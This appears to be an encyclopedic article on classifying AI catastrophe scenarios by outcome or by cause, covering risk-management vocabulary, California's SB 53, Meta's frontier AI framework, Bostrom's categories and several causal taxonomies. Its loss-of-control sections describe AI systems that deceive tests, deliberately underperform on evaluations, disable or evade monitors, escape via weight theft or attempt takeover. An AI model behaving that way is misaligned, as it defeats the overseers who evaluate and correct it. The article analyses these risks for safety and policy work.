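# Classifying AI catastrophe scenarios by outcome, and the problem of cascading causes

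## Causes, events and outcomes in a catastrophe scenario

An AI catastrophe scenario describes how an artificial intelligence system could contribute to harm on a very large scale. Companies that build AI, legislators, forecasters and researchers compile lists of these scenarios. Many group them by the harm they end in, such as a pandemic, a war or human extinction. Others group them by cause, such as a criminal with a capable model or a fault in the software. A single scenario can have several causes and lead to several kinds of harm, so it can fit under more than one heading, and the heading chosen affects how likely the scenario seems and what people do to prevent it.

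### From risk source to consequence

Most of the vocabulary comes from general risk management. The usual starting point is *Risk management* (2018), a guideline from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) for organisations of every kind. It defines risk as the "effect of uncertainty on objectives", which is too abstract to use for classification, but its narrower terms are useful. A risk source is an element that can give rise to risk, alone or in combination with others. An event is an occurrence, or a change in a particular set of circumstances. A consequence is an outcome of an event that affects somebody's objectives. ISO's companion vocabulary, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Risk Management* (2022), adds the term hazard, meaning a source of potential harm. A hazard can be a risk source, but the term covers only harm, whereas ISO's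 "risk" also includes good surprises.

At Teton Dam in southeastern Idaho, the hazard was the water behind the dam. The risk sources included highly permeable rock under the dam and the builders' failure to seal it well. The event was the breach of the embankment on 5 June 1976, during the first filling of the reservoir. The case study *Teton Dam (Idaho, 1976)* gives the consequences as a flood over more than 300 square miles, 11 deaths and about $400 million in damage. The bad foundation led to the breach through a process engineers call internal erosion, or piping, in which water seeped through the core of the dam and carried soil away. The Independent Panel to Review Cause of Teton Dam Failure concluded in *Failure of Teton Dam* (1976) that this process destroyed the dam.

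A mechanism is the process that produces the harm. It runs from the risk sources to the event and sometimes beyond. At Teton, the mechanism was piping through a badly sealed foundation. An outcome is the final harm in a scenario, which at Teton was the deaths and the ruined property. A causal pathway is the ordered series of steps from the first cause to the outcome.

These labels depend partly on where an analyst starts. Under ISO's definition, an event can itself be a risk source, and a risk source may have its own sources, as Koessler and Schuett (2023) point out in *Risk assessment at AGI companies*, a review of techniques that AI developers could borrow from other industries. The low-level outlet at Teton is also hard to classify. The builders had not finished it, so nobody could draw the reservoir down as it filled. Investigators thought the dam would most likely have failed anyway,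 but the missing outlet made the flood worse. It was a risk source that increased the size of the consequence but hardly affected the event.

Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, applies the same terms to AI. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Chin treats the model's capability as the hazard, the release of an agent as the event, and mass injury and death as the consequence. Chin concedes that the line between hazards and other risk sources is somewhat subjective, and chooses capability because it has both good and bad uses and because developers already test for it. An analyst could draw a different chain by starting from the malicious customer, and I see nothing in the definitions that rules this out.

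### Catastrophic and existential risk

There is no agreed threshold for how much harm counts as catastrophic. California's legislature wrote one into law in 2025 with SB 53 (text in AGORA's online policy archive, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law covers frontier models, which it defines as general-purpose models that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that such a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The casualty threshold is a political choice, and an earlier version of the bill, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, set it at 100 people.

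Researchers usually mean something far bigger. Koessler and Schuett loosely describe a catastrophe as several million deaths, or severe disruption to the global social and political order, and Chin uses nearly the same words. The organisers of the Existential-Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 forecasting exercise, defined it as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. With about eight billion people alive, that is some 800 million deaths, or 16 million times the Californian figure, so two people who agree that a risk is catastrophic may have very different scales of harm in mind.

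In the definition Chin adopts, an existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction is the clearest case and the only one with a ready numerical threshold, which the forecasting tournament's organisers set at a human population below 5,000. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 20% and the chance of extinction at 6%. The median "superforecaster", a person with a record of accurate short-range predictions, gave 9% and 1%.

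A population count cannot capture all of existential risk. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction and finds at least two problems, the first being that humanity will die out sooner or later anyway. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, list two endpoints besides extinction. One is irreversible collapse, in which people may survive but permanently lose the capacity to preserve or rebuild a viable civilisation. The other is permanent disempowerment, in which humanity loses meaningful influence over its future but may remain alive and prosperous.

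Because of that last possibility, whether existential risks are a subset of catastrophic ones, as is usually assumed, depends on the definition of "catastrophic." They are if the term includes severe disruption of the political order, but not under California's definition, because a bloodless and permanent loss of human control might never injure 50 people or damage any property. Severity alone also does not make a catastrophe existential. Sienicki and Sienicki observe that human populations live far apart and in different circumstances, so even an unprecedented global disaster does not by itself imply that everyone dies. Anyone who claims that a disaster would cause extinction has to explain why intervention, survival and adaptation would all fail.

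### Many mechanisms, many outcomes

The same kind of event can result from different mechanisms and lead to different outcomes. For example, Washington State Department of Ecology's *Historical incidents & failures* attributes 34 percent of US dam failures to overtopping, 30 percent to foundation defects, and 20 percent to piping and seepage. Fewer than 4 percent of US dam failures cause a fatal flood, according to the National Performance of Dams Program.

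AI could lead to mass death from disease in different ways, with much the same epidemic each time. A malicious person could use a model with biological skills to make and release a pathogen, the case Chin maps. An AI system that runs laboratory experiments could also release a dangerous strain accidentally because of a design fault. Competitive pressure could contribute to either if a developer in a hurry skipped the tests that would have caught the problem.

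A single mechanism can also lead to very different harms, which belong far apart on a list of outcomes. Koessler and Schuett describe a highly capable system that seeks power because its goals differ from those its developers intended, and that might eventually take control and push human concerns aside. If it succeeded, humanity could go extinct, or people could permanently lose power while everyone remained fed and housed. If engineers stopped it partway, the harm might be limited to a few billion dollars of damage to the computer networks it had seized.

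One can picture a table with mechanisms down the side and outcomes along the top, and a tick in each cell for which somebody can describe a credible scenario. Sorting by outcome means reading the columns, and sorting by mechanism means reading the rows. If every row and every column held exactly one tick, the two lists would be the same list under different names. In practice "mass death from disease" collects ticks from several rows, so a reader who knows only the heading cannot work out what went wrong. (A scenario may also pass through several columns in turn, when one harm sets off another.)

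### What a taxonomy has to do

A taxonomy is a system of headings for sorting things, and Koessler and Schuett strongly recommend that AI developers use one to organise their understanding of the risks. People expect a taxonomy to cover every scenario, place each one under only one heading, produce the same answer when two people apply it separately, and help somebody make a decision.

Mathematicians call a classification with neither gaps nor overlaps a partition, in which every scenario falls under exactly one heading. Working taxonomies often fall short of this. The *Definition* of "hazard" from the United Nations Office for Disaster Risk Reduction (UNDRR) excludes armed conflict, which other bodies of law govern. That is sensible for a disaster office, but someone who used its headings to classify AI scenarios would have nowhere to put a war. UNDRR also admits that tsunamis are difficult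 to categorise, since they begin as geological events and become coastal floods. It classes dam failures as technological hazards but adds that technological hazards may result directly from natural ones, so a dam failure caused by an earthquake could arguably go under both headings.

Adding an "other" category closes every gap in a taxonomy, but the category is of little use. This is a reason not to judge a taxonomy by its completeness alone.

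Getting different users to classify an event the same way is harder. Teton is difficult to file under the causes that Washington's dam officials list, because the panel found piping and the builders had neglected the foundation. One clerk could enter it under "piping and seepage" and another under "foundation defects", and the evidence would support both. The Association of State Dam Safety Officials' *Earth Dam Failures* says that the types of failure are often interrelated, as when seepage weakens the soil and the structure then gives way. So headings based on causes overlap as well. PreventionWeb's *Suggested List of Hazards for the Purpose of Measuring Global Targets*, a United Nations list for tracking disaster losses, acknowledges some of this. It calls its grouping only a suggestion and says that some hazards may change family depending on "the actual event and loss trigger".

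Whether such flaws matter depends on the decision being made. An inspector can use a list of the causes of dam failure to decide what to check, such as the spillway, the foundation and the seepage. The same list is nearly useless to a county official who has to evacuate the valley and needs to know how deep the water will be and when it will arrive. A list of floods by depth and extent would serve the official better, but it wouldn't help the inspector find a leak. Each list omits information the other user needs, but some omission is necessary because a list that kept every detail would no longer group anything.

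### Four users and their questions

For AI catastrophes, at least four kinds of user come to the list with different questions.

Before releasing a finished model, a developer has to decide whether release makes a severe harm likely enough to justify withholding or restricting the model. According to AGORA's copy of SB 53, large frontier developers must publish how they review their risk assessments and the adequacy of their precautions as part of the decision to deploy. Identifying a possible outcome establishes what is at stake, but to act on it, the developer has to trace the pathway back to something the company can control, such as a capability of the model or customers' access to it. This is a practical argument for Chin's choice of capability as the hazard.

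Legislators must decide which harms, and whose conduct, should trigger a duty, and consider whether an outsider can tell when the duty applies. California's lawmakers combined an outcome with a short list of mechanisms. The 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage count only if the model gave expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, evaded the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carried out a cyberattack or certain acts that would be crimes if a human committed them. If 60 patients died because of an ordinary design fault in a model that hospital staff were supervising, the harm would be large enough, but the case would fall outside the definition. The definition therefore doesn't cover everything that could go wrong, though it may be quite reasonable as the basis for a legal duty, since it limits what a developer must answer for. The lawmakers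 also told the state's Department of Technology, when it advises on which models and developers the law should cover, to aim for definitions that are simple to apply and that people other than the developer can verify.

An insurer or forecaster asks how probable a loss of a given size is within a given period. (Insurers often say "peril" where disaster planners say "hazard", according to PreventionWeb's *Hazard*.) A clear threshold is very useful to them, because a forecast of "catastrophe" that doesn't specify a size can't be shown to be right or wrong. Overlapping categories are a particular problem, because anyone who adds up the estimates may count the same deaths twice.

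An emergency planner has to work out what people will need, how much of it and where, and much of the answer is the same whatever the cause. UNDRR describes biological hazards by features such as infectiousness, incubation period and the share of patients who die, and a hospital can plan around those figures without knowing whether a criminal or a software fault released the pathogen. Similarly, SB 53 requires reports of critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services to include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the developer was using the model internally, but it does not list the cause as a separate item. The cause still matters to the planner, because an attacker who has released one pathogen may release another, and a planner who mistook the attack for an accident would not be holding anything in reserve.

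## Choosing outcome categories

Outcome categories group scenarios by the harm they end in, whatever caused it. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) set out one of the best-known sets, sorting existential disasters into bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers. In a bang, intelligent life on Earth dies out fairly suddenly, through an accident or a deliberate act of destruction. In a crunch, human life goes on but never develops into "posthumanity", Bostrom's word for a much more capable successor to present-day humanity. In a shriek, some form of posthumanity arrives but realises only a narrow band of what was possible and desirable. In a whimper, a posthuman civilisation slowly and irrevocably loses the things people value.

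Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, replaced these with plainer classes based on whether and how humanity reaches "technological maturity", a level of productivity and control over nature close to the feasible maximum. In human extinction, humanity dies out before reaching maturity. In permanent stagnation, it survives but never reaches maturity, perhaps because civilisation collapses and does not recover. In flawed realisation, it reaches maturity in a dismal form that cannot be remedied. In subsequent ruination, it reaches maturity with good prospects but later loses them permanently.

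Given a complete history of the future, an analyst could classify it by first asking whether humanity reached maturity. If it didn't, the analyst would ask whether humanity survived. If it did reach maturity, the analyst would ask whether things were bad from the start or went bad later. The resulting categories are close to a partition, but a civilisation that stalled for a million years and then died out would, on a literal reading, meet the definitions of both extinction and stagnation.

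The revision also removed causes from the definitions. A bang had to result from an accident or a deliberate act, whereas extinction in the 2013 scheme can happen in any way. Within each category, the 2002 paper lists causes. Those under bangs include nuclear war, badly programmed superintelligence and asteroid impact. Nanotechnology has separate entries for deliberate and accidental misuse, but a single entry for engineered pathogens covers both a terrorist's doomsday virus and a mousepox strain that Australian researchers made lethal by mistake. Bostrom admits that the line between accident and intent can blur, and adds a catch-all entry, "something unforeseen".

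These classes are useful for considering what is at stake in the very long run, but much harder to use for a decision about one product. A nuclear war might kill everyone, or it might destroy a civilisation that people later rebuild, so its class depends on what happens in the centuries afterwards. Bostrom notes that anyone who claims a collapse would be permanent needs to explain why recovery would not occur. A company releasing a model needs categories based on the model's more direct effects.

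### From outcomes to tests at Meta

By the end of 2025, twelve companies had published policies for managing severe risks from their most advanced models, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems. All the policies in METR's original 2024 comparison used capability thresholds, which are levels of model skill that trigger extra precautions. Meta starts from a harm and works back to the skills a model would need to cause it.

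Under the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, dated 7 April 2026, staff first choose a set of catastrophic outcomes that the company must try to prevent. They then run threat modelling exercises, with outside experts where appropriate, to find causal pathways that might be enough to produce each outcome. Meta calls these pathways threat scenarios. For each scenario, staff identify the enabling capabilities (the skills a model would need) and sometimes the model's propensities (what it tends to do). Finally, they test the model for these before adding any safeguards, to get an upper bound on the risk.

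One cyber outcome, for example, is the automated discovery and reliable exploitation of critical "zero-day" vulnerabilities (flaws for which no fix exists yet) in popular software, causing large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. In the threat scenario, an AI system finds and exploits flaws that would take a team of human experts a month or more to find, using much less money or time than would be possible without frontier AI. The enabling capability is finding and exploiting flaws in large, real code repositories.

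Meta first tests the model on simple hacking puzzles, giving it ten attempts at each and counting a puzzle as solved if any attempt works. A model that scores below 75% in every category of puzzle is rated "moderate or lower", and testing can stop there. If it reaches 75% in any category, Meta provisionally rates it "high" and moves on to realistic tasks. For example, the model would confirm the rating by producing working code that exploits a critical flaw in a popular code base, where exploitation would plausibly lead to widespread casualties or significant financial loss.

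Developers have to judge whether an exploit would lead to harm, since nobody can test for casualties. Meta makes that judgement when it decides which flaws count as critical. A procedure that starts from outcomes still ends in a capability test, and the chosen outcome mainly affects which capabilities developers test and what level of capability they consider too high.

Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), published on 9 July, applies the procedure to a released model. Muse Spark 1.1 solved 92.9% of the challenges in Cybench, a public set of hacking puzzles, on a single attempt. It scored only 0.8% on ExploitGym and 0.5% on CyScenarioBench, two other cyber benchmarks. Meta concluded that it could not rule out a "high" rating for cybersecurity before safeguards, although in one passage it wrote more firmly that the model had demonstrated capabilities at that level. It rated the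 model without safeguards "high" for chemical and biological risk and "moderate or lower" for loss of control. After adding safeguards, Meta judged the remaining risk "moderate or lower" in all three areas and released the model.

### The four criteria for inclusion

An outcome has to meet four criteria to get on Meta's list:

- Plausible: staff can identify a causal pathway to the outcome, and at least one threat scenario along it that they can simulate.
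- Catastrophic: the harm would be large in scale, devastating and potentially irreversible.
- Net new: nobody can currently bring about the outcome at that scale, with that kind of actor or at that cost, using existing tools but no general-purpose AI.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the impact at once, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

Meta leaves gradual or partly repairable harms to its other safety processes.

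Only two of the criteria, "catastrophic" and "instantaneous or irremediable", describe the harm itself. Judging whether an outcome is "plausible" or "net new" requires a view of how it would come about. For example, a nuclear attack would be catastrophic, but Meta keeps nuclear risk on a list of emerging concerns because an attacker's main obstacle is getting the materials, which expert information from a model does not supply. That may well be right, but it is a claim about how an attack would happen. A reader who sees no nuclear heading on the main list could easily mistake its absence for a judgement about severity.

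Meta's main argument for starting with outcomes is that they are "more stable and enduring" than the capabilities of any particular model. A test of one kind of programming skill may be out of date within a year, but people will still want to prevent mass poisoning. Meta still expects to remove outcomes that stop meeting the criteria and to add others when new capabilities or new kinds of attacker appear.

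### What changed after 2025

The 2025 framework is a test of that argument. The policy archive AGORA labels its copy version 1.1 and dates it 3 February 2025, while the change log in the 2026 document lists only one version for 2025, with the same date. Meta (2025) covered only cybersecurity and chemical and biological weapons. It already gave durability as a reason for its approach, though more cautiously, calling the thresholds "somewhat durable".

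Fourteen months later, the chemical and biological headings had barely changed. Meta had extended one, on high-impact weapons in the hands of highly skilled actors, from biological weapons to include chemical ones. All three cyber headings had changed. In 2025, the first was the automated end-to-end compromise of a well-protected corporate network, which might not hurt anyone. In 2026, it became a substantially lower barrier or cost for a cyberattack that causes large-scale casualties or significant financial loss. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, had criticised the bar for the original cyber outcomes as very high. The new heading at least specifies a harm, but it does not quantify "large-scale" or "significant".

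Meta also changed how it assesses a model's part in a scenario. In 2025, a model reached the top rating, "critical", if it would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario, meaning one that "would not occur without this particular model". Lawyers call this a but-for test, and it works badly when there are several sufficient causes. Suppose two companies sell models that could each guide a small group through making a chemical weapon. If either model were unavailable, the group could use the other, so neither model would meet the test if it were applied strictly.

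The 2025 version had a lower rating, "high", for a model that gave significant uplift without enabling a scenario, so such a model might still have been restricted. The test for the most serious category was still demanding. Meta assessed whether a model could help an attacker complete one essential part of the pathway, without which the attacker could not achieve the outcome. If the model could, Meta would pause development and look for other barriers later in the pathway. If it found some, it could add them to the framework as new scenarios and lower the model's rating to "high".

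Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a scenario, which it defines as being "a material factor in a given outcome". More than one model can be a material factor, so a model can now meet the test even if a rival's product would also contribute. The new test is also vaguer, because a material factor could be anything from indispensable help to a modest saving of time. Meta has to use evaluations and expert judgement to decide what counts.

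The older test survives in part of the definition of "critical". There are two ways for a model to reach that rating. One is for its continued development to be capable of contributing substantially to a threat scenario, for instance while engineers are training it or building tools around it. The other is for its deployment to be capable of uniquely enabling a scenario, when Meta cannot mitigate that risk in the planned setting. If deployment would contribute substantially but not uniquely, the model is "high", and Meta must reduce the risk before release but does not have to restrict further development. The change log's description of "substantially contribute" as the primary standard is accurate, but the older wording still affects when the strictest controls apply. (The appendix keeps a definition of "uniquely enabling" too, without the sentence about scenarios that would not occur.)

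A smaller edit to the net new criterion may matter as much. In 2025, Meta compared an outcome with what people could do using existing tools and resources. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that includes Meta, counts other frontier models among those tools. On that reading, an outcome would stop being net new as soon as one company had released a model that made it possible. The Forum describes a related problem, "risk creep", in which many models each add a little risk over what is already available, so the total keeps growing even though no single model crosses the threshold. In version 2, Meta compares the outcome with a world without general-purpose AI, so rivals' models can no longer raise the baseline.

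According to the change log, Meta replaced "Stop" with "Develop with Mitigations" for critical models and "Do not release" with "Deploy with mitigations" for high ones. The practical difference is smaller than the change in wording, because the 2025 version already allowed development to resume once Meta had found adequate mitigations.

### The exception for loss of control

Meta's 2026 framework added loss of control, which it defines as a situation in which people can no longer steer, change, confine or switch off AI systems that could have significant effects in the world, and have no feasible way of regaining that power. The category starts from this situation rather than from harms. Meta lists two outcomes under it: losing the ability to evaluate an AI system's safety before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor its behaviour in operation.

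Both categories are failures of safeguards, which are steps along a causal pathway, and nobody has died or lost property in either. The scenarios under them are also steps. New capabilities might appear faster than a company can test for them, or a system might behave well in tests and differently afterwards. It might also disable its monitors or learn to evade them.

Meta gives two reasons for the exception. Many of the ways loss of control could lead to disaster involve the failure of the same few control mechanisms, and the resulting harms, including their timing, may not be reasonably foreseeable. In a footnote, Meta connects these failures to disaster by assuming that catastrophic harm "would eventually materialize" once a system ceases to perform as intended.

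This exception shows an important limit of outcome-led lists, which work only if somebody can name the harms in advance. When one mechanism can lead to almost any harm, a list of harms will be long, speculative and probably incomplete, so it makes more sense to watch the step that the pathways share. Meta prefers outcomes elsewhere because they are more stable than capabilities, but here the control mechanisms are more stable than the outcomes. The same reasoning could apply in other domains. For example, Meta mentions the theft or escape of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, both as a route to chemical and biological harm and as a way for an AI system to get out of its developers' control.

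The new headings also fit the four criteria awkwardly. Losing the ability to monitor a system is not in itself devastating, so it counts as catastrophic only under the footnote's assumption. That assumption is disputable, since a system can stop performing as intended in trivial ways. It is more reasonable under Meta's definition, which rules out recovery, but not every listed scenario meets that definition. For example, a company whose tests can no longer keep up with its models could presumably stop and write better tests.

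Loss of control isn't separate from the other domains either. If a model can recognise a test and deliberately underperform, its scores for biology and hacking may be too low, and the ratings that depend on them may be wrong. Meta's evaluation of Muse Spark 1.1 includes a section on this kind of selective performance in the catastrophic risk domains under loss of control.

The exception was still probably a good decision. Meta's early checks for loss of control measure whether a model can complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more, and whether it can carry out a side task whose objective competes with that of its main task. Meta could not run a comparable test for human extinction. If it had insisted on naming a final harm, it would have had to invent one or leave loss of control out, as it did in 2025.

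### Headings in codes and statutes

The Frontier Model Forum found consensus emerging around three domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, advanced cyber threats, and advanced autonomous behaviour, which covers systems that act against human intentions or rapidly improve themselves. Every member's framework included at least two of them. The Forum also lists four features that make a risk suitable for such a framework: heightened marginal risk, severity and scale, credibility, and velocity and irreversibility. These match Meta's criteria almost one for one, but Meta's 2025 framework came out four months before the Forum's report and was among those the Forum surveyed, so the match is not independent evidence that these are the right criteria.

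The Forum is less strict than Meta about where analysts should begin. It says they may start from a catastrophic context, such as a cyberattack that crashes a financial market, or from a model's capabilities, and that effective threat modelling typically combines the two. A list built only from catastrophic contexts will miss uses of a capability that nobody has yet connected to a disaster.

The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, introduced in 2025 to help developers voluntarily comply with the EU's AI Act, lists four systemic risks: CBRN, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. The first three resemble the Forum's domains, but harmful manipulation has no counterpart in the Forum's or Meta's domains. It means using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers. A manipulated population might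 elect a bad government, refuse a vaccine or start a riot, so this category describes an early cause that could lead to different final harms.

American state law is more precise about quantities. California's SB 53 sets thresholds of more than 50 casualties or more than $1 billion in property damage, and it covers harm to which a frontier model will "materially contribute". This causal standard resembles the "material factor" in Meta's current definition, and neither requires that the harm would have been impossible without the model. SB 53 also excludes risk from information that is publicly available in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model, the broad class of general-purpose models that includes frontier models. That exclusion has much the same effect as Meta's net new criterion.

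The harm must also come from a "single incident", so no one can reach the threshold by adding up unrelated harms. If a model gave bad advice in 60 separate conversations over a year and one person died after each, there would be more than 50 deaths, but they would come from 60 incidents. Fraud is harder to judge. Suppose an AI system, acting without meaningful human oversight, steals $10,000 from each of 200,000 people, for a total of $2 billion. A court might treat the campaign as one incident because one system planned it, or as 200,000 thefts because each victim fell for a separate deception. Large-scale fraud is one of Meta's three cyber outcomes, and there the losses plainly add up across victims, so the same scheme could be catastrophic under Meta's definition but not California's.

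New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bill the legislature passed in 2025 used the term "critical harm" and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. Later amendments rebuilt the law on California's model and adopted its threshold of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Commentary from 2025 describes the earlier bill, but compliance depends on the amended text.

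### Hybrid categories

Most of these headings are hybrid categories, which mix an outcome with a mechanism. The table separates the two parts for some of them. "Implied" means the heading suggests a harm without stating it.

| Heading | Where it appears | Harm | Mechanism | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction | Bostrom | The end of humanity | None | Outcome |
| Medium-impact weapons for low- and moderate-skill actors | Meta | Mass injury or death (implied) | Misuse by small groups | Hybrid |
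| Scaled fraud, extortion and scams | Meta | Casualties or financial loss | Automated deception | Hybrid |
| Loss of ability to monitor AI | Meta | None | Failure of oversight | Mechanism |
| Advanced cyber threats | Frontier Model Forum | Disrupted services (implied) | Cyberattack | Hybrid |
| Advanced autonomous behaviour | Frontier Model Forum | None | AI acting against human intentions | Mechanism |
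| CBRN risks | EU Code | Mass injury or death (implied) | Attacks or accidents with dangerous materials | Hybrid |
| Harmful manipulation | EU Code | Distorted beliefs or decisions | Persuasion and deception | Hybrid |
| Catastrophic risk | SB 53 | More than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage | Weapons help, evasion of control, or unsupervised attacks and crimes | Hybrid |

Six of the nine categories are hybrids and only one is a pure outcome. Some of these labels are debatable. Manipulation, for example, could be called a mechanism if distorted beliefs count as a step towards a harm, but relabeling it would not bring the nine categories closer to a list of outcomes.

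Hybrids are useful because "mass death" is too broad to assign to a team or turn into a test, while "small groups acquire chemical weapons" is specific enough to suggest which experts to call and what to ask the model. But a hybrid covers only the mechanisms its author had in mind. All five of Meta's chemical and biological scenarios begin with a group of people trying to obtain or improve a weapon. An AI system that ran a laboratory and released a dangerous strain by accident could kill just as many people, but it would fit none of them. The EU Code's heading covers this case because it includes accidents as well as attacks. Someone comparing the two lists by their short labels would see biological risk on both and could easily miss this difference.

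### Four reasons for sorting by outcome

Meta's most emphasised reason for classifying by outcome is stability, but its own revisions only partly support this. The broad harms stayed the same between 2025 and 2026. The working headings, which determine what gets tested, changed whenever Meta reconsidered a mechanism or a threshold, as it did for all three cyber outcomes. Bostrom's top-level categories changed less, perhaps because they are so general, but even he replaced posthumanity with technological maturity. Broad outcomes are stable but give testers little guidance.

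A second reason to classify by outcome is that it makes losses comparable. If an epidemic and a cyberattack both kill people and destroy property, a planner can measure both on one scale and decide which deserves more money. The insurance-style categories of Carpenter and co-authors rely on the same idea. In 2025 Meta similarly argued that focusing on outcomes lets it concentrate on the most urgent dangers instead of spreading effort over theoretical risks from particular capabilities.

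That works only if each heading specifies a size of harm, and Meta's mostly don't. Thresholds also vary between institutions. According to the Frontier Model Forum, the UK's National Risk Register classes an event as catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in economic damage. That is at least 20 times California's threshold of 50 casualties, which includes serious injuries as well as deaths. Comparing lives with money is harder still. California's alternative threshold is $1 billion, which works out at $20 million per casualty, but there is no reason to think legislators meant this as a price, and it would value a death and a serious injury equally. For existential outcomes, the comparison depends on moral philosophy. Bostrom treats his four classes as comparably serious because each would blight nearly all future generations, and he estimates the loss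 by assuming that the value of lives adds up and doesn't depend on when people live. A reader who rejects those assumptions may rank the classes differently.

Outcome categories are also meant to make clear who is responsible for each risk, and they largely do so for response, since a health ministry has to deal with any epidemic and a grid operator has to restore power after any blackout. Responsibility for prevention depends on the mechanism. A model's developer and the police could stop a terrorist from misusing it, while a laboratory's managers and whoever designed its software could prevent an accident there. Hybrid headings seem to have clear owners partly because they include a mechanism. At Meta, biosecurity specialists helped to assess Muse Spark 1.1 for chemical and biological risk, but the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk are responsible for ratings and release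 decisions in every domain.

The last reason, and probably the best, is that people who disagree about causes can still agree about outcomes. Meta acknowledges that experts disagree considerably about how and when AI capabilities will develop. Someone who expects AI systems to pursue their own goals and someone who finds that idea absurd can both want to prevent an engineered pandemic, and can work from the same list. The Frontier Model Forum says the risks in these frameworks are "generally acknowledged across jurisdictions", which makes them easier to govern than risks that cultures see differently.

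The lists show less agreement than that suggests. The EU Code includes manipulation, but the Forum's consensus domains do not. The Forum and the EU Code both include nuclear and radiological risks, which Meta is still studying. Meta's framework did not include loss of control until 2026. Everyone involved agrees that a nuclear explosion or a permanent loss of human control would be harmful, but they disagree about whether AI offers a credible route to it, whether existing tools would work as well, and whether anyone can test for it yet. The first two questions are about causes, so people who set aside their dispute about causes when they agreed on the harms have to return to it when they decide which headings to include.

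## Sorting by cause instead

Other researchers classify scenarios by cause. Their schemes differ a good deal, mainly because a causal pathway has many steps and each group has chosen a different one to classify.

### How a system becomes dangerous

*Taxonomy of Pathways to Dangerous AI* (Yampolskiy, 2015) classifies AI systems by when they became dangerous and where the danger came from. The timing is either before or after deployment (release into ordinary use). The source is a deliberate human act, a human mistake, the system's surroundings, or a change the system makes to itself. The paper gives examples for each of the eight combinations.

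| Source | Before deployment | After deployment |
|---|---|---|
| On purpose | A saboteur trains the system on unsafe data | A hacker reverses the system's goal, so it maximises cancer cases instead of curing them |
| By mistake | Designers give the system goals that conflict with human values | The system misinterprets a spoken command |
| Environment | Researchers run an AI program extracted from an alien signal | A cosmic ray flips a bit in the hardware |
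| Independently | The system acquires its own goals while improving itself | The system passes every test for years, then tries to take over |

Yampolskiy writes that most of the problems could go in several categories of the grid and that he put each where it was most likely to occur. A dangerous property can enter at both stages, and the line between them is very blurry for a system that keeps improving itself. The sources also overlap, because the designer of a deliberately malevolent AI can build in any of the other faults, which is why he considers this kind the most dangerous. If a criminal designed a system to rewrite its own goals, the system would belong under both "on purpose" and "independently".

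The category for mistakes includes AI systems whose designers made no mistake by their own standards. For example, people in the West might consider a system that correctly enforces Sharia law for the Islamic State malevolent, and the Islamic State might think the same of a system that correctly enforces liberal democracy.

The grid does not sort by severity. In the category for independent changes after deployment, Yampolskiy mentions both IBM's Watson learning to swear from bad data and an AI takeover.

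Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023), in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, leave out timing and use four sources: malicious use, an AI race, organisational risks and rogue AIs. They call these causes intentional, environmental or structural, accidental, and internal, respectively, which is close to the older list. The biggest change is that competition replaces cosmic rays and alien software as the environmental cause. This competition pushes companies and armed forces to deploy unsafe systems or hand control to them, and governments can at least try to address it.

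The borders between the four are uncertain. If a thief steals a model from a careless company, the theft is malicious and the carelessness is organisational; Hendrycks and colleagues list it under organisational risks. They put the deliberate release of uncontrolled AI agents under malicious use, although the result is a rogue AI. The same category includes their example of a research team that publishes a biology model hoping to save lives, and somebody else turns it into a weapon. The team was reckless but not malicious. They acknowledge that the sources interact, since severe malicious use could destabilise society and make the other risks more likely.

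### Misuse, accident and structure

By 2019 many people who worked on AI policy divided its risks into misuse, where a person uses AI unethically, and accidents, where a system behaves in a way nobody intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019) objected in *Thinking About Risks From AI* that both terms direct attention to "the last step in a causal chain". They proposed adding a structural perspective, which covers how a technology changes people's incentives and how existing incentives affect the way people build and use it.

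Their historical example is the European railway system before the First World War. On one prominent account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise quickly and completely or not at all, which helped bring about a war that few governments wanted. The trains ran as designed and nobody misused them. AI could have a similar effect on nuclear deterrence. If it helped one country track another's missiles and submarines, the second country might fear losing its ability to retaliate, and might escalate early in a crisis. The resulting war might not involve any AI systems.

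Zwetsloot and Dafoe distinguish the perspectives by asking what would have to change for the risk to fall. Changing one agent would considerably reduce the risk of misuse or an accident, by removing an attacker's motive or making an engineer more careful. A structural risk would stay about the same whichever individual changed.

That test is hard to apply to their main modern case, the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in early 2018. Commentators first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for the emergency brake to prevent the crash, but engineers had switched the brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit. The crash was plainly an accident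 with structural causes. One stubborn engineer might have prevented it, but another engineer under the same pressure might well have switched the brake off too.

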